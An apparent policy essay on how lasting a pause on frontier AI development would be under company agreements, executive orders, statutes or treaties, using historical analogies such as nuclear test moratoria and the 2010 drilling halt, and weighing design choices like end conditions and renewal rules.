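**A company agreement** would provoke the least resistance from its members, because they chose it, but outsiders would resent it. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, quote Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objecting to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". Such an agreement is also fragile. If five companies sign and each has an independent 10 percent chance of leaving in a given year, the chance that at least one leaves within a year is 41 percent, and the rest would probably follow. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear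 weapons in late 1958 without a treaty, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the United States did so two weeks later.

**An executive order** would be quick to issue, but opponents could soon challenge it in court. In April 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him eight weeks later. A closer parallel is the six-month halt to deepwater drilling that the Obama administration ordered in May 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Drilling companies sued, and a federal judge blocked the halt in June. The government issued a new version in July and lifted it in October, about seven weeks early, once it had written stricter safety rules. Although the companies won in court, they still could not drill for most of the planned six months. An AI order meant to last for years would also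 have to survive a presidential election.

A pause enacted by statute would face its strongest opposition before it passed. Repealing it afterwards would be hard, especially if Congress had passed it over a veto, because many of the same legislators would have to reverse themselves. Opponents would probably try instead to cut the regulator's budget and narrow the definition of a frontier model, which would require much less support.

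A treaty that included China would take away the opponents' best argument. They would then have to argue that China was cheating, which would be hard to disprove without good inspections. The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it, and American officials also complained that China had never been bound by it. According to Huamani and Chan, Amodei ranks possible international agreements from easiest to hardest: banning a few obviously dangerous uses, testing models before release, putting a speed limit on self-improving AI, and a full pause. A pause under a treaty with China is therefore the kind most likely to last, but also the least likely to be agreed.

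### Months or years

Opponents of a short pause may find it cheaper to wait than to fight. Suppose a pause costs a company $1 billion a month, and a campaign to end it would take four months and have a one-in-four chance of success. Winning would save the company two months of a six-month pause, so the campaign is worth an expected $500 million. If the pause lasts three years, winning would save 32 months, and the campaign is worth $8 billion.

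The industry's behavior fits this. In August, Siegler (2026) observed in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the frontier seemed "sort of paused" even though nobody had formally agreed to stop. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that in November Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial". Companies evidently can tolerate delays of weeks when they choose them, but they might fight even a short compulsory pause to avoid setting a precedent.

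The overhang that worries Belrose would also be much smaller after a pause of months than after one of years. Belrose assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years. At that rate, a dollar would buy about 15 percent more after six months, 2.3 times as much after three years and 16 times as much after ten. These figures leave out better training methods and any chips that companies stockpile, so the real jump could be larger.

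A short pause may not last long enough to help. If its supporters then ask for an extension, opponents will have had months to prepare, and the company in the example will have a reason to pay for a campaign.

### Designs that lower the risk, and what they cost

Clear conditions for ending a pause give opponents an alternative to repeal, because they can work toward meeting the conditions. Opponents also have less reason to fear that a temporary halt will become permanent. That fear is reasonable. In March 2011, after the Fukushima accident, Germany shut its oldest nuclear reactors for three months, and by that summer it had decided to abandon nuclear power altogether. The drawback of clear conditions is that companies can train models to pass a known test without making them safe. If the conditions are too strict for anyone to meet, opponents will notice that the promise of an end is empty.

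**Continued access to existing models** would keep most users and businesses from joining the losers, and it would leave safety researchers with something to study. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere worked similarly by letting countries keep testing underground. The treaty is still in force, but the United States carried out more tests after signing it than before. If an AI pause allowed continued access, any danger existing models already pose would remain. Belrose pointed out that better chips would also let those models do more. And the companies would keep earning money that they could spend on lobbying.

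Paying the losers can make them accept a change they would otherwise fight. In 2004 Congress abolished the quotas that had limited tobacco growing since the Depression, and had tobacco companies pay quota owners and growers about $10 billion over ten years. Compensating AI investors would cost much more. Five percent of the combined value of OpenAI and Anthropic is nearly $100 billion, and few voters would want to give them that. Companies might also start expensive projects just before a pause if they expected to be paid for them. Helping workers, or paying companies to use idle computers for medical and safety research, would cost less. Some of the industry's skills can be put to other uses, since Anthropic is already moving more than 100 employees to safety work, according to Constantin.

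A pause that expires unless Congress renews it reassures its opponents but is also easier for them to end. From 1981 Congress banned new oil and gas leases along much of the coast through a provision that it had to renew every year. It renewed the ban for more than a quarter of a century despite opposition from a very rich industry, then let it lapse in 2008 after gasoline passed $4 a gallon. The ban lasted longer than the analogy with *Roe* would predict, but it had defenders whom an AI pause would lack, in coastal towns that depended on tourism and fishing. Congress could instead have a pause continue unless both chambers voted to end it. Supporters would then need to win the vote in only one chamber to keep it. However, a pause could then outlast the reasons for it, and opponents would fight much harder to stop it from passing.

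Clear conditions and access to existing models would probably do the most to keep a pause of a few months in place. A pause of several years would also need a renewal rule that favors its supporters and a way to update its definition of a frontier model without a new vote each time.

### When reversal matters less

The damage from reversing a pause depends on what the pause was for. Landymore reports that Anthropic delayed its next model mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. Ending the delay does not undo those improvements once the company has made them.

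A longer pause could work the same way. Suppose governments need a year to train inspectors and develop a reliable method of detecting large training runs. If opponents end a planned three-year pause after 18 months, the inspectors and the method still exist. Opponents could abolish the inspectorate too, but they would need to win a separate fight.

If a pause is meant to prevent superintelligence until researchers know how to control it, and learning how takes ten years, a reversal after 18 months would mostly just postpone the danger. It could even increase the danger if companies raced to use the hardware they had accumulated. Supporters who fear an early reversal therefore have good reason to start with the work that would outlast the pause.
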